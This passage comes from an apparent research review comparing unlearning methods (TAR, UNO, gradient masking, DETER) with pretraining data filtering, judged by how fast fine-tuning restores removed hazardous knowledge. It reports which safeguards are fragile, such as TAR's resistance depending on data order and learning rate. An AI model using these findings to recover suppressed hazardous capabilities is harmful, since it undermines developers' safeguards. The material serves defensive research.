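| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2% to 60.7% |

These averages are some evidence that fast recovery is an artifact, because TAR starts from an ordinary model that had learned everything. But Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied for low-rank fine-tuning and for some learning rates that they hadn't simulated. TAR also lowered the model's retained accuracy by 10.6 points on average. They didn't compare TAR with a filtered model, so the results don't show how much of the gap it closed.

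Qi and colleagues independently re-tested TAR and, according to Tamirisa and colleagues, found that its resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the data. Glarou and Jaggi cite the same re-test as evidence that stronger fine-tuning settings can substantially reduce the durability that developers report. A model that had lost the facts shouldn't regain them because the same examples arrive in a different order, so this sensitivity suggests that TAR hinders the attacks it has simulated more than it removes knowledge.

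Chance can also change which defence looks stronger. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares representation noising with BECON by how harmful a model's answers are after fine-tuning. On the first random seed, representation noising scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5, where lower is better. That ranking was misleading, because on the next two seeds representation noising scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6. Some of the DETER comparisons use only one fine-tuning run, and all of them use only one pretraining run per model.

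### Image generators that relearn more slowly than retrained ones

Small image generators provide a case where unlearned models were harder to teach than a model that had never trained on the target. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made one generator forget the digit 1 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another forget male faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Their method continues training on the retained images with an extra penalty:

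$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNO}}=L_R(\theta)+\beta\cos^2\vartheta$$

where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the gradients of the loss on retained and on forgotten images. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small step that improves the retained images leaves the loss on the forgotten ones unchanged, so continued training doesn't bring them back.

Mandal and Gottwald then trained each generator for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and measured how much the share of forgotten images in its output rose. The table shows this rise divided by the rise for a generator retrained without the forgotten images, so a value below 1 means the generator relearned more slowly than the retrained one. UNO-S alternates the method with gradient surgery, which trains only in directions at right angles to the forgotten images' gradient. Feature unlearning is an earlier method.

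| Method | Digit 1 (MNIST) | Male faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | Not tested |

Gradient ascent's result of zero doesn't count as a success, because the method ruined the generator. A standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612. The other four methods kept image quality close to the original generator's, so the slow relearning of the digit 1 after those methods isn't a sign of general damage.

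On MNIST, all four had about the same resistance, and on CelebA, all four were less resistant than retraining. The difference between the two datasets therefore seems to come more from the data and the generators than from the unlearning method. Male and female faces share most of their features, so a generator that still produces good female faces needs little change to produce male ones. This doesn't explain why the unlearned digit models were slower than the retrained one.

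The test may also measure something other than recovery. Each result comes from one run and 128 generated images. The published ratios correspond to whole numbers of images if the retrained digit generator produced 111 more images of the digit 1, an increase equal to 87% of the sample. Only about 11% of MNIST digits are 1s, so training on 20 copies of one digit had evidently pushed the generator to produce little else. The speed of this collapse isn't a good measure of how fast a generator regains a lost ability. The MNIST result is a weak counterexample to the claim that unlearned models always relearn faster. It also involves no independent facts of the kind that filtering withholds from a language model.

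### Which part of the gap is removable

Selective gradient masking comes closest to refuting the view that the gap is fundamental. With a modest increase in compute, it made a model that had learned biology as slow to relearn it as a model trained on strictly filtered text. The method keeps biology out of most of the weights from the start, so there is no need to erase it later from weights that have other uses. A developer can therefore remove most of the gap by planning for it before pretraining. DETER's results suggest that some such methods can resist relearning better than filtering the text does.

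The results for finished models are much less encouraging. Gradient ascent after pretraining added almost nothing to filtering, gradient masking left most of the hazardous knowledge in the original experts, and TAR's resistance was unreliable and had serious drawbacks. Distillation and UNDO approached or matched filtering in small models, but they needed much of the compute of a new pretraining run. So far, the fundamental view's claim about rebuilding has held up for ordinary models. But this evidence comes from failed attempts, and no one has shown that a method needing less compute is impossible.

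Part of the gap may remain because the model uses some of the same features for related subjects. DETER's suppression of medicine also damaged biology. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent only to the medical tokens in each document, biology generally suffered less relative to medicine, but the model was also easier to attack. At 113 million parameters, two such versions needed 2.4 and 2.9 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, compared with 3.1 times for the version that suppressed whole documents. These differences are small, and errors in the token labels may explain them. If they hold in larger models, some of the resistance comes from damaging features that the model also uses for biology, and a developer who wants to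 keep biology would have to give up that part of the resistance.
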